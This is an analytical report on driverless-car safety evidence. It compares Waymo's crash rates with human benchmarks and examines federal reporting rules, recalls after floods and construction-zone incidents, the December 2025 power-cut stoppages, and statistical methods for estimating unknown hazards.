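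These judgements are subjective, but they match police involvement reasonably well. According to the federal records, the police had some involvement in 68% of the crashes that the researchers had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the rest.

Of the 159 possibly reportable crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, or 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

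The same study's data show how much the reasonable-person test affects the comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The table compares three ways of counting Waymo's driverless crashes with the human rate of 4.06.

| Which Waymo crashes count | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |
| Reportable or maybe reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
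| Clearly reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

Anyone who divides the number of Waymo crashes in federal reports by Waymo's mileage and compares the result with a published human crash rate is making an unfair comparison. The federal reports include every Waymo crash, however minor, while the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police.

Another easy mistake is to compare a fleet's rate, which counts crashed vehicles, with a human rate that counts crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore look more than 70% worse if an analyst compared it with the rate of 1.9.

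An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 brought the federal reporting rules closer to police rules. Companies must now report a crash without injuries if it did more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, they must report it only if no other vehicle was involved or if their own vehicle struck something. Waymo must therefore report a crash in which its car puts a $500 dent in another car, but not one in which another car does the same to a Waymo. No data on human drivers follow such a rule, so Waymo (2025) announced in the release notes for its safety data that it would stop comparing crash rates that include minor damage. The rule does not affect comparisons of injury or airbag crashes, which companies must still report.

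### Results for cities and for cyclists

The overall figure of 68% conceals large differences between cities.

| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

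The Austin result means very little. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had two. An exact Poisson interval for Waymo's rate there runs from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. (The Institute's press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), says 4% higher, which is what the unrounded rates give.)

San Francisco's human crash rate is only about half of Phoenix's, yet the two cities' human injury-crash rates are nearly the same, 1.27 and 1.33. More than half of the police-reported crashes in San Francisco hurt someone, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is more likely because the police data miss more of San Francisco's minor crashes than because fewer happen there. In its release notes, Waymo mentions systematic underreporting of property-damage crashes in California, and Arizona's reporting threshold was only $300. If San Francisco's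 minor crashes are underreported, the 35% understates how much better Waymo did there.

The pooled human rate also gives Los Angeles a lot of weight, because the city accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting the city rates by Waymo's miles instead lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 but barely changes the reduction, which falls from 68% to 67%.

The study does not show whether Waymo's driverless cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo's cars had three possibly reportable crashes with cyclists, and human drivers would have had about 2.5 over the same distance. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's rate could be anywhere from just over a third of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

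Waymo's own figures, which cover more than five times as many miles, look much better. They include 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, 86% fewer than the 65 expected of human drivers. But that benchmark is equivalent to 0.24 crashes per million miles, while the Institute's human rate for all police-reported crashes with cyclists is 0.05. At the Institute's rate, human drivers would have had about 14 such crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and chance could easily explain the difference between 9 and 14. The Institute's rate is probably too low for this comparison, because it covers whole urban regions and Waymo drives mostly in dense areas, where there are presumably more cyclists. So the evidence that Waymo is safer for cyclists depends on the choice of benchmark, unlike the overall injury result.

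### Two injury rates for one city

The gap between 6.71 and 1.27 in San Francisco has several causes, and it is possible to estimate how much each contributes.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without that correction, its benchmark would be about 4.56.

The benchmarks also cover different years: the Institute's 1.27 is an average for 2022 to 2024, while Waymo's 2025 data files use a 2022 benchmark. The Institute's rate was 1.39 in both 2022 and 2023, then fell to 1.09 in 2024. The number of injury crashes barely changed that year, but the region's official mileage jumped by 29%, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports mileage. For 2022 alone, Waymo's benchmark is 4.56, or 3.3 times the Institute's 1.39.

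Most of what remains seems to be geography. The Institute's human rate covers the whole San Francisco urbanized area, including Oakland. Waymo takes data from the counties in which it operates, and then gives more weight to the places where it drives most. It divides each city into cells of about half a square mile. If hᵢ is the human crash rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is

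B = Σ wᵢhᵢ

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If a taxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix would average 5. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would therefore match the overall human average, but its crash rate would be 40% lower than that of humans with the same mix of driving.

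Across all of Waymo's cities, this weighting raised the injury benchmark by 29% in data up to July 2024. If the effect in San Francisco was similar, using the county rather than the region accounts for a further factor of about 2.5. This rough estimate also includes the effect of smaller differences, such as Waymo excluding trucks and buses from the human data.

Waymo's choice of geography is better for comparing its driving with that of people on the same streets. Its correction for underreporting, which adds unreported crashes to the human count, is less reliable. The correction comes from a national estimate with no confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary from place to place. Teoh and colleagues avoid it by removing minor crashes from Waymo's count.

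Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers under both methods. Its own figures give 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 90% below its benchmark. The Institute's figures give 0.31, which is 76% below the human rate of 1.27. The least favourable comparison sets Waymo's 0.67 against the Institute's 1.27. This is unfair to Waymo, because it counts minor injuries only for Waymo and takes the human rate from safer roads, but Waymo's rate is still 47% lower. Even the upper end of the interval for Waymo's rate, about 0.87, is below 1.27.

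The result for all cities is similarly robust. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes, which falls to 74% without the underreporting correction and to roughly 66% without either that correction or the street weighting. The main method has also passed peer review, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), but reviewers can check only whether the choices are reasonable, and several reasonable choices exist.

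### Empty cars, new cars and attentive drivers

Driverless taxis often travel with nobody inside to injure, which a human-driven car never does. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect using federal reports from all companies. Of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of the human crashes. Among driverless crashes with passengers aboard, the share was 44%. Empty vehicles therefore explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

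Waymo replies that its injury counts include everyone in the crash, such as pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags in its vehicles go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also 82% below the human benchmark, with no correction for underreporting. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, but they do explain some of it. If the empty Waymos in the Institute's study had injured people in as large a share of their crashes as the occupied ones did, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

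Whether to correct for the number of people in the cars depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. Fewer people in cars means fewer people hurt, which benefits a city, but driving empty also adds miles. If half of a taxi's miles were empty, replacing one mile of a passenger's own driving would take two taxi miles, and an 82% reduction per vehicle mile would become 64% per passenger mile. Waymo does not publish how many of its miles are empty.

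Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Recent cars with automatic emergency braking crash less often than old ones regardless of who is driving, so the cars themselves might account for some of Waymo's lower crash rate. The insurer Swiss Re studied this with Waymo, using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with the latest generation of human-driven vehicles, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

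These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so newness can explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. The study is also useful because claims do not depend on whether somebody called the police, and a liability claim requires somebody to hold the driver responsible. However, Waymo took part in the study, and it covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

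The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or asleep. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the vehicles either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. For simulated tests, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard. Waymo cannot turn the model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

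Attentive drivers would match Waymo in the Institute's study only if they crashed at less than a third of the average rate. If people drove a tenth of their miles impaired or distracted, and crashed ten times as often on those miles, attentive drivers would crash at 53% of the average rate, and Waymo's rate would still be 40% below theirs. If such driving were more common or more dangerous than that, Waymo's advantage could disappear. So the evidence that Waymo is safer than the average driver is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer than a careful one.

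Professional drivers might be the most natural comparison for a driverless taxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers. Its crash rates range from 14 to 64 per million miles, far above the Institute's 2.40 for human drivers in the region, presumably because they include minor contacts. The data included only about a million driverless miles from Waymo. Waymo now says that no public source allows a comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers across the range of outcomes the company reports.

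### What the federal records leave out

The largest gap in the data is mileage. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats incident reports without mileage as surveillance because they can show that something went wrong, but comparing performance also requires knowing how many chances there were for it to go wrong.

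The descriptions of the crashes are also poor. The companies write them, and nearly all of those that Teoh and colleagues read were partly or entirely blacked out. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions by the reasonable-person test and found that many omit facts that appear elsewhere in the same report. The model classified 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment, and 46% of those in which the report named a police agency, as not reportable because the description didn't mention the airbag or the police. A count that relies on descriptions alone will be too low.

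A company's wording can also affect which vehicle appears to have hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the company's account. Towing is misleading too, because companies tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. The reports contain 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the automated vehicle was usually the one that was hit.

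Some harms do not appear in any crash rate. A driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance may cause the patient's death without being in a crash. Waymo points out that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but they do not include delays to the traffic behind it.

Vague records can mislead even an assessor who tries to be cautious. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) apply conservative Bayesian inference to a safety monitor that either allows what the driving software proposes or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They ask what an assessor loses if the records show that the monitor failed but not in which way.

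Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference when there have been no failures, but it matters a great deal after even one. In one example, the assessor reaches 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate after about 900 billion correct decisions, and then the monitor fails once. If the assessor takes the type of failure into account, regaining that confidence requires about 10 trillion further correct decisions. An assessor who ignored the type would ask for only about a thousandth as many, while believing this to be the conservative answer.

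The difference arises because a good monitor might sometimes intervene needlessly but almost never miss a danger. If the assessor cannot rule that out beforehand, a single missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. Under weaker prior beliefs, no amount of further success restores the confidence. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types that the records allow and using the lowest.

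Their numbers describe one component's decisions and can't be converted into miles or crashes. They also depend on successes and failures being recorded correctly, which isn't always the case in the federal crash reports. But the same problem could easily arise with a fleet. After a first fatal crash, an assessor would want to know whether the vehicle failed to detect the victim or detected them and chose badly, and the company may have blacked out that part of the description.

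### When the benchmark decides the answer

Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either benchmark, though the size of the reduction depends on which one is used. For a company closer to the human rate, the choice could determine whether its cars appear safer than human drivers at all. With 3 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, it could advertise 55% fewer than human drivers on Waymo's benchmark, but its rate would be more than twice the human rate on the Institute's. A regulator should therefore settle the benchmark and the rules for counting crashes before seeing the company's results.

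Crash reports alone can't be used to compare a company's crash rate with a human benchmark, because the rate also depends on the miles driven. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors owned, had 32 possibly reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco before it stopped driverless service in October 2023. Human drivers in the region would have had about that many over 13 million miles. Cruise's crash rate would therefore be about the same as the human rate if it had driven 13 million miles there, but more than four times as high if it had driven 3 million.

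They can show what kinds of crash a company's vehicles have. In rear-end crashes serious enough to pass Jang's severity test, automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Without the dominant operator, the figure is 14, with an interval from 0 to 45, so the other companies' vehicles also seem to hit the vehicle in front less often than they are hit from behind. But a fleet could have this pattern and still crash far too often, for example if its vehicles brake so abruptly that other drivers keep running into them.

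Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless from supervised miles. Companies already have these numbers, so reporting them should take little effort. Until a company does so, regulators have no statistical basis for concluding that its vehicles are safer than human drivers, and Waymo's record does not provide one for other companies. Regulators could reasonably require a company to publish its mileage before giving it a permit to expand.

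## Dangerous situations that nobody has listed

Crash rates measure dangers that a fleet has already encountered, but the international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) also requires developers to address dangers the fleet has not yet encountered.

The standard describes driving in terms of scenarios, which are sequences of scenes, actions and events, such as a tree falling onto the street 50 metres ahead and the vehicle responding. Developers sort scenarios by whether they have identified them and whether the vehicle's behaviour could lead to harm. Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, describes the result as four quadrants, one of which contains the unknown hazardous scenarios.

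Nobody can give a current example of an unlisted dangerous situation, since naming it would make it known, but there are plenty of past examples. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman mentions an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones. A road worker in a yellow vest was an unknown hazardous scenario for that system until Koopman's team discovered the problem.

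The yellow vest is a *triggering condition*, a feature of a situation that turns a latent weakness of the system, here in the detector, into hazardous behaviour. That behaviour causes harm only if the worker is in the vehicle's path and nobody prevents the collision. People in yellow vests stand in the road more often than other people do, so an engineer who multiplies the rate of yellow vests by the rate of pedestrians in the vehicle's path will underestimate the danger, even if it is on the list. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 wears such clothing and one in 10,000 is in the vehicle's path. Multiplying the rates gives one pedestrian in 10 million, so rare that the weakness could stay hidden for a long time, but the true figure would be much higher.

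The standard requires a developer to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is also acceptable, rather than just declare its list complete (summarised in Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). The recommended methods are exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period. Road miles are useful because a crash counts whether or not anybody had listed its cause, so the rule of three covers known and unknown causes together. However, the distance required is a problem. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce it and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

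### Three ways to miss a danger

A developer may be unprepared for a danger because nobody imagined it, because the developer specified the wrong response to it, or because the developer judged it too rare to matter.

These failures look much the same to a bystander, but they need different remedies. More road testing may reveal a situation that nobody imagined, but it is a slow way to find a wrong rule, which a reviewer could find by reading the specification. A developer's judgement that a danger is too rare to matter can also become wrong within a few years, as its cars drive more miles. If a car meets some danger once per 100 million miles, a test fleet that drives a million miles a year will meet it about once a century. Waymo now drives about 200 million miles a year, so it would meet the same danger about twice a year.

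Three of Waymo's recent failures show how hard the sorting can be.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water swept the car into a creek, SFist reported. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

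Waymo had clearly anticipated floods, since the software detected the water and responded to it, but the response was wrong. SFist suggests that it was probably an overcorrection, because some earlier Waymo vehicles had stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles. If so, the same change that made the cars less likely to block traffic also made them more dangerous.

On six occasions in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo blames software that gave too much priority to avoiding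 other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The wrong priority is another case in which Waymo anticipated a danger but chose the wrong response. The failure of recognition fits none of the three descriptions, because Waymo knew about construction zones and wanted its cars to stay out of them, but the cars did not perform as intended. Even so, a list can include a broad type of scenario and still omit a specific version of it. Waymo's list surely included "construction zone" but may not have included "cones across the next lane, with another hazard ahead."

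On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came faster than the staff could answer them, so cars waited where they were.

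The Voice of San Francisco reported 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a city hearing, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

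Waymo had listed dark traffic signals as a hazard and had a sensible rule for them, but it had not prepared for hundreds of its cars meeting them on the same evening. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. It seems most likely that the company knew of this danger and either judged it too rare or assessed it when the fleet was smaller and did not reassess it. It is also possible that nobody at Waymo had considered it. Only the company's internal hazard records could show which explanation is correct.

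Almost anyone listing dangerous situations would include floods, roadworks and power cuts, and San Francisco has particular reason to expect a large power cut because it has earthquakes. None of the three is therefore a clear case of something nobody could have imagined.

### How one power cut stops a fleet

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, for 800 cars. To use invented numbers, suppose that on an ordinary day each moving car needs help once every 50 minutes, and each request takes an assistant one minute. About 16 assistants would then be busy at any time. If the cars needed help independently of each other, that number would vary by only about four, and a manager who looked at the records could conclude that the 70 assistants would never all be busy at once.

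Now suppose the power fails and each moving car needs help once every five minutes. If c is the number of assistants, q the rate at which a moving car needs help and s the time a request takes, the number of cars still moving settles at

D = c / (qs)

once every assistant is busy. With 70 assistants, q = 0.2 per minute and s = 1 minute, that is 350 cars. Another 70 cars are getting help, and the remaining 380 are standing in the street waiting for it, for more than five minutes each time. About 133 assistants would be needed to keep up.

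The number of moving cars does not depend on the size of the fleet. If Waymo had 1,600 cars there and the same 70 assistants, 350 would still be moving, but 1,180 would be waiting. Doubling the fleet would triple the number of cars blocking the street without carrying more passengers.

The real numbers are not public, and at the hearing Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems fair, but the problem still belongs in the safety case, because ISO 21448 explicitly covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard.

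### The heavy-tail argument

In a well-known argument, Philip Koopman says that fixing each problem after it appears may not be enough, however diligently developers do it. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and the developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every kind of surprise that appears. One world has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000, and within each world all kinds are equally common.

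If there are K kinds and each occurs at a rate of r per mile, the rate of surprises that remains after n miles of testing is

K × r × e^(−rn)

because e^(−rn) is the chance that testing has missed any given kind. The results are very different:

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
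| Kinds seen at least once | 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | almost certainly no surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the second world, the vehicle is 1% better after the developer has fixed nearly a thousand real faults. Removing 90% of the surprises this way would take 230 billion miles of driving, or more than a thousand years at Waymo's present pace.

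The real world presumably has some common surprises and many rare ones. Suppose half of the risk comes from 50 kinds of surprise as common as those in the first world, and half from 50,000 kinds as rare as those in the second. The first billion miles of testing and fixing would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 2.02 million. The second billion would increase it to only 2.04 million. A company would see quick progress at first and could easily expect it to continue.

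The arithmetic is right, so the conclusion depends on there being very many separate dangers, each of them rare. Koopman's best support for this is that ordinary things can combine in unusual ways. A person with one hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian leaning on a fixed pole, or a construction worker who is about to turn the sign round to "slow". Ten features of a scene, with five possible values each, give almost 10 million combinations. However, most of these combinations don't need a response of their own, so there are far fewer separate dangers than combinations. For example, a vehicle should stop for a child in the road whatever the colour of the parked cars.

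The argument also assumes that fixing one danger does nothing for the others, which is too pessimistic for a vehicle that brakes for any solid object in its path. Such a vehicle does not need to learn about sofas and mattresses separately. If each of the 995 fixes in the second world also dealt with 50 kinds of surprise that nobody had seen, with no overlap, about half of the risk would disappear. Koopman accepts part of this in his *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which says that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help.

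But Waymo's construction-zone fixes did not generalise well. It took measures after the Phoenix events, yet a month later seven of its cars entered construction lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo then updated its software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, CBS News reported. A fix may also fail to correct the fault it was meant for, a possibility the calculation excludes. Koopman cites Waymo's trouble teaching its cars to stop for school buses, and speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to remove.

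Finally, a surprise matters here only if it is dangerous. If Waymo's cars met one every million miles and each caused a serious crash, they would have had about 271 serious crashes by June 2026, but they had three. Even at the upper end of the interval for that count, only about 3% of such surprises could have ended in a serious crash. So either Waymo's cars meet fewer surprises than Koopman's example assumes, or they usually get through them without hurting anyone badly. This is good evidence that surprises are not both frequent and deadly on the streets where Waymo has driven, but it is not evidence about freeways, snow or cities where it has not.

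Koopman's more recent writing weakens the argument by defining edge cases more broadly. He now counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if it is common, and says that a vehicle that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has by definition met one. Under that definition, edge cases are bound to be the central problem. But the heavy-tail calculation applies only to dangers that are individually rare. Flooded roads and freeway construction zones are too common to qualify, so the recalls so far show that Waymo still has work to do on common dangers but are not evidence of a heavy tail.

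### Estimating the share of events that will be new

The two imaginary worlds produce the same number of surprises during testing, but a developer could tell them apart by counting repeats. Each kind of surprise turns up about ten times in the first world, while almost every surprise in the second is the only one of its kind.

The Good-Turing estimate uses this difference. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. If a developer has recorded n events, and f₁ types of event appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about

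f₁ / n

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 120 types appear only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%. This estimate comes from setting each event aside in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 9,999. For 120 events it does not, so 1.2% of the log would have been new to someone who had seen the rest.

If the fleet logs an unusual event every 100 miles, it will encounter a new type about every 8,300 miles. A fleet that drives 500,000 miles a day, slightly less than Waymo does, would encounter about 60 new types a day at first. That rate would fall as the new types are added to the list.

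In Koopman's second world, the estimate after a billion miles would be 990/1,000, or 99%, which is almost exactly the share of the risk that remains. In the first world, it would be about zero. The estimate is accurate in both worlds even though it requires no assumption about how many types exist or how common they are. *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that it is less stable when the log is short. With 50 events and three types seen once, the estimate is 6%, but one more or one fewer such type would change it to 8% or 4%.

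A bigger difficulty is that the estimate depends on what someone decides to count as a type. If the log has a single type called "something unusual", no type appears only once and the estimate is zero. If it records every event in full detail, no two events are alike and the estimate is 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect with data from wearable motion sensors. Its 1,533 recordings fall into 14 types if only the activity counts, and into 78 if sensor tilt and movement intensity count as well. With still finer divisions, types with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the total.

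Two events should belong to the same type if the vehicle's software handles them the same way. But a developer who knew which events those were would understand the software well enough to have little need for the estimate. In practice, the estimate is more useful for comparisons. If a fleet's estimate is 1.2% in Phoenix and 5% in a new city, based on the same types and a similar number of events, the new city probably contains much that is missing from the Phoenix list.

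The estimate also leaves out severity. The 1.2% could consist entirely of harmless things, such as odd hats and inflatable snowmen, or it could include a washed-out bridge. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each type by its consequences, but nobody can assign a weight to an unseen type. And a car that drives past a danger without detecting it may not log anything.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the world stays the same and that events are independent. A new kind of scooter breaks the first assumption, and the San Francisco power cut broke the second. A log that contained no city-wide power cuts before that evening could have contained hundreds of entries about this one afterwards, so the type would never have been counted as a singleton, although it had happened only once. A developer should count such an event as one power cut, however many cars it affected.

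### Restricting where and when the vehicle drives

The most direct way to avoid unknown dangers is to drive in fewer places. A fleet that stays off freeways avoids every freeway hazard, including those that nobody has thought of. Gansch and Adee, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, recommend this kind of prevention before other measures, but they do not expect it to be enough in an environment as open as a road.

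Waymo first responded to the flood on the day of the accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads where and when flooding was more likely. This restriction is weaker than a ban on freeways, whose locations are known, because it works only if somebody knows where the water will be. About a month later, a Waymo entered floodwater in Atlanta, according to CSBN News (2026), and the company paused service in four cities, according to a headline in FeedBagel's *Waymo issues software recall to make robotaxis safer around flooded roads*.

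### Scenario catalogues and coverage

Developers also collect scenarios in catalogues and measure how much of the operational design domain those scenarios cover. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) tested several such measures on more than 40,000 kilometres of driving filmed by drones on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and labelled them with 18 tags for things like the position and speed of nearby vehicles. One measure checks whether every tag appears at least a chosen number of times in every category, and with that number set at 10, coverage was 100%.

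Another measure is the share of recorded time that falls within any scenario, which was only about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories describe. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised this measure to 100% too.

The coverage percentage measures how well the data fill a set of categories that somebody has chosen. Adding categories can be reasonable, but it can also raise the percentage without any new driving. Data with full coverage of German motorway traffic would not show what happens on a flooded road in Texas. De Gelder and colleagues are clear about this limit and leave completeness, which a regulator would want to know about, for future research.

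Lists of difficult cases also depend on who writes them. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that one published scheme treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, while Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler drive only in traffic jams. They would define a corner case by how scarce it is in the training data, so identifying one would depend on how well software can detect unfamiliar inputs.

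Catalogues of dangerous situations are still useful, although they are unsuited to measuring what they leave out. A developer can use them to check each new software version against every danger it knows about, and to generate new variations for simulation.

### Stopping when in doubt

A vehicle that doesn't understand a situation can slow down or stop, and it need not know what the danger is. But stopping has costs of its own. If H is the harm from driving on into a real danger and C is the harm from stopping for nothing, a vehicle should stop when the probability p of a real danger satisfies

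p > C / (C + H)

If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the vehicle should stop when the chance of deep water is above about 0.1%. At that threshold, it will stop for many puddles. A designer tired of complaints about these stops may set the threshold higher than the risk justifies, and something similar may have happened before San Antonio.

The power cut also showed that C depends on what the other cars are doing. One taxi waiting at a dark junction is a small nuisance, but several hundred can block an ambulance. Each car decides as though it were the only one, so a threshold that is right for a single vehicle can be wrong for a fleet.

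A car can respond cautiously to a danger only if it detects that something is wrong. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone, for example, won't slow down for it. Waymo's June software lowers the speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is sensible because the car can slow down without first confirming that it is in one.

### Asking a person for help

Koopman considers remote assistance the most promising way to handle rare situations, and thinks robotaxis need it in all but very restricted conditions. People can often work out what to do in a situation they have never seen before. He lists four requirements: the car must request help when it needs it, the assistant must understand the scene, the assistant must have enough time and control to solve the problem, and the assistant must not make a mistake that the car cannot correct.

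Waymo's record contains failures of at least three of these. One car drove past a ramp-closure sign that it had not recognised, so nothing prompted it to request help. In the power cut, the cars requested help when they needed it, but the answers came too late. In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a car that a school bus did not have its signals on. Remote assistance therefore helps most when one car at a time meets a situation its software flags as uncertain, and least when the software is wrong with high confidence or every car needs help at once.

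After the power cut, Waymo changed its system so it can alert the whole fleet to an outage. Cars that meet dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance," a Waymo manager said, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same queue from forming again, but it also removes a human check when junctions are most unusual, with police officers directing traffic by hand at some of them. The change is probably an improvement, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals. However, it makes safety depend more on whether the cars can recognise a police officer in the dark, and it would not help in an emergency that the company had not foreseen and prepared a message for.

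### Deciding with an incomplete list

A regulator who waited for a complete list of dangers would never permit a driverless car, and nobody demands such a list from human drivers. Once a service is running, its crash record includes any crashes caused by unlisted dangers, so those dangers can't be doing more harm than the record shows. An incomplete list alone is therefore no reason to stop Waymo on the streets where it already drives.

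The record is much less useful for deciding whether to allow driving on new kinds of road, because the vehicles haven't yet encountered the unlisted dangers there. If the fleet there grows in steps, a regulator could check before each step whether the share of events of a new type has fallen and whether the new types have proved harmless. The developer should also have to show its hazard records, including the dangers it judged too rare and the mileage it assumed in judging them. A judgement based on a million miles a year needs to be reviewed long before the fleet reaches 200 million miles a year.

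Dangers that affect a whole fleet need their own limit, because more miles on ordinary days provide almost no evidence about them. In the queue example, doubling the fleet tripled the number of cars stuck in the street. Before a company doubles its fleet in a city, a regulator could ask it to rehearse a power cut or an earthquake with the staff who would actually be on duty, and refuse the expansion if the cars cannot clear the road. To pass such a test, Waymo would have to disclose its staffing, which it declined to do at the hearing in March.

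## Learned components whose behaviour cannot be checked by inspection

A developer may list "people in costumes" as a danger and still not know whether its vehicles detect them. The detector is a neural network, which doesn't contain a rule for what counts as a person that an engineer could look up, as ordinary software would.

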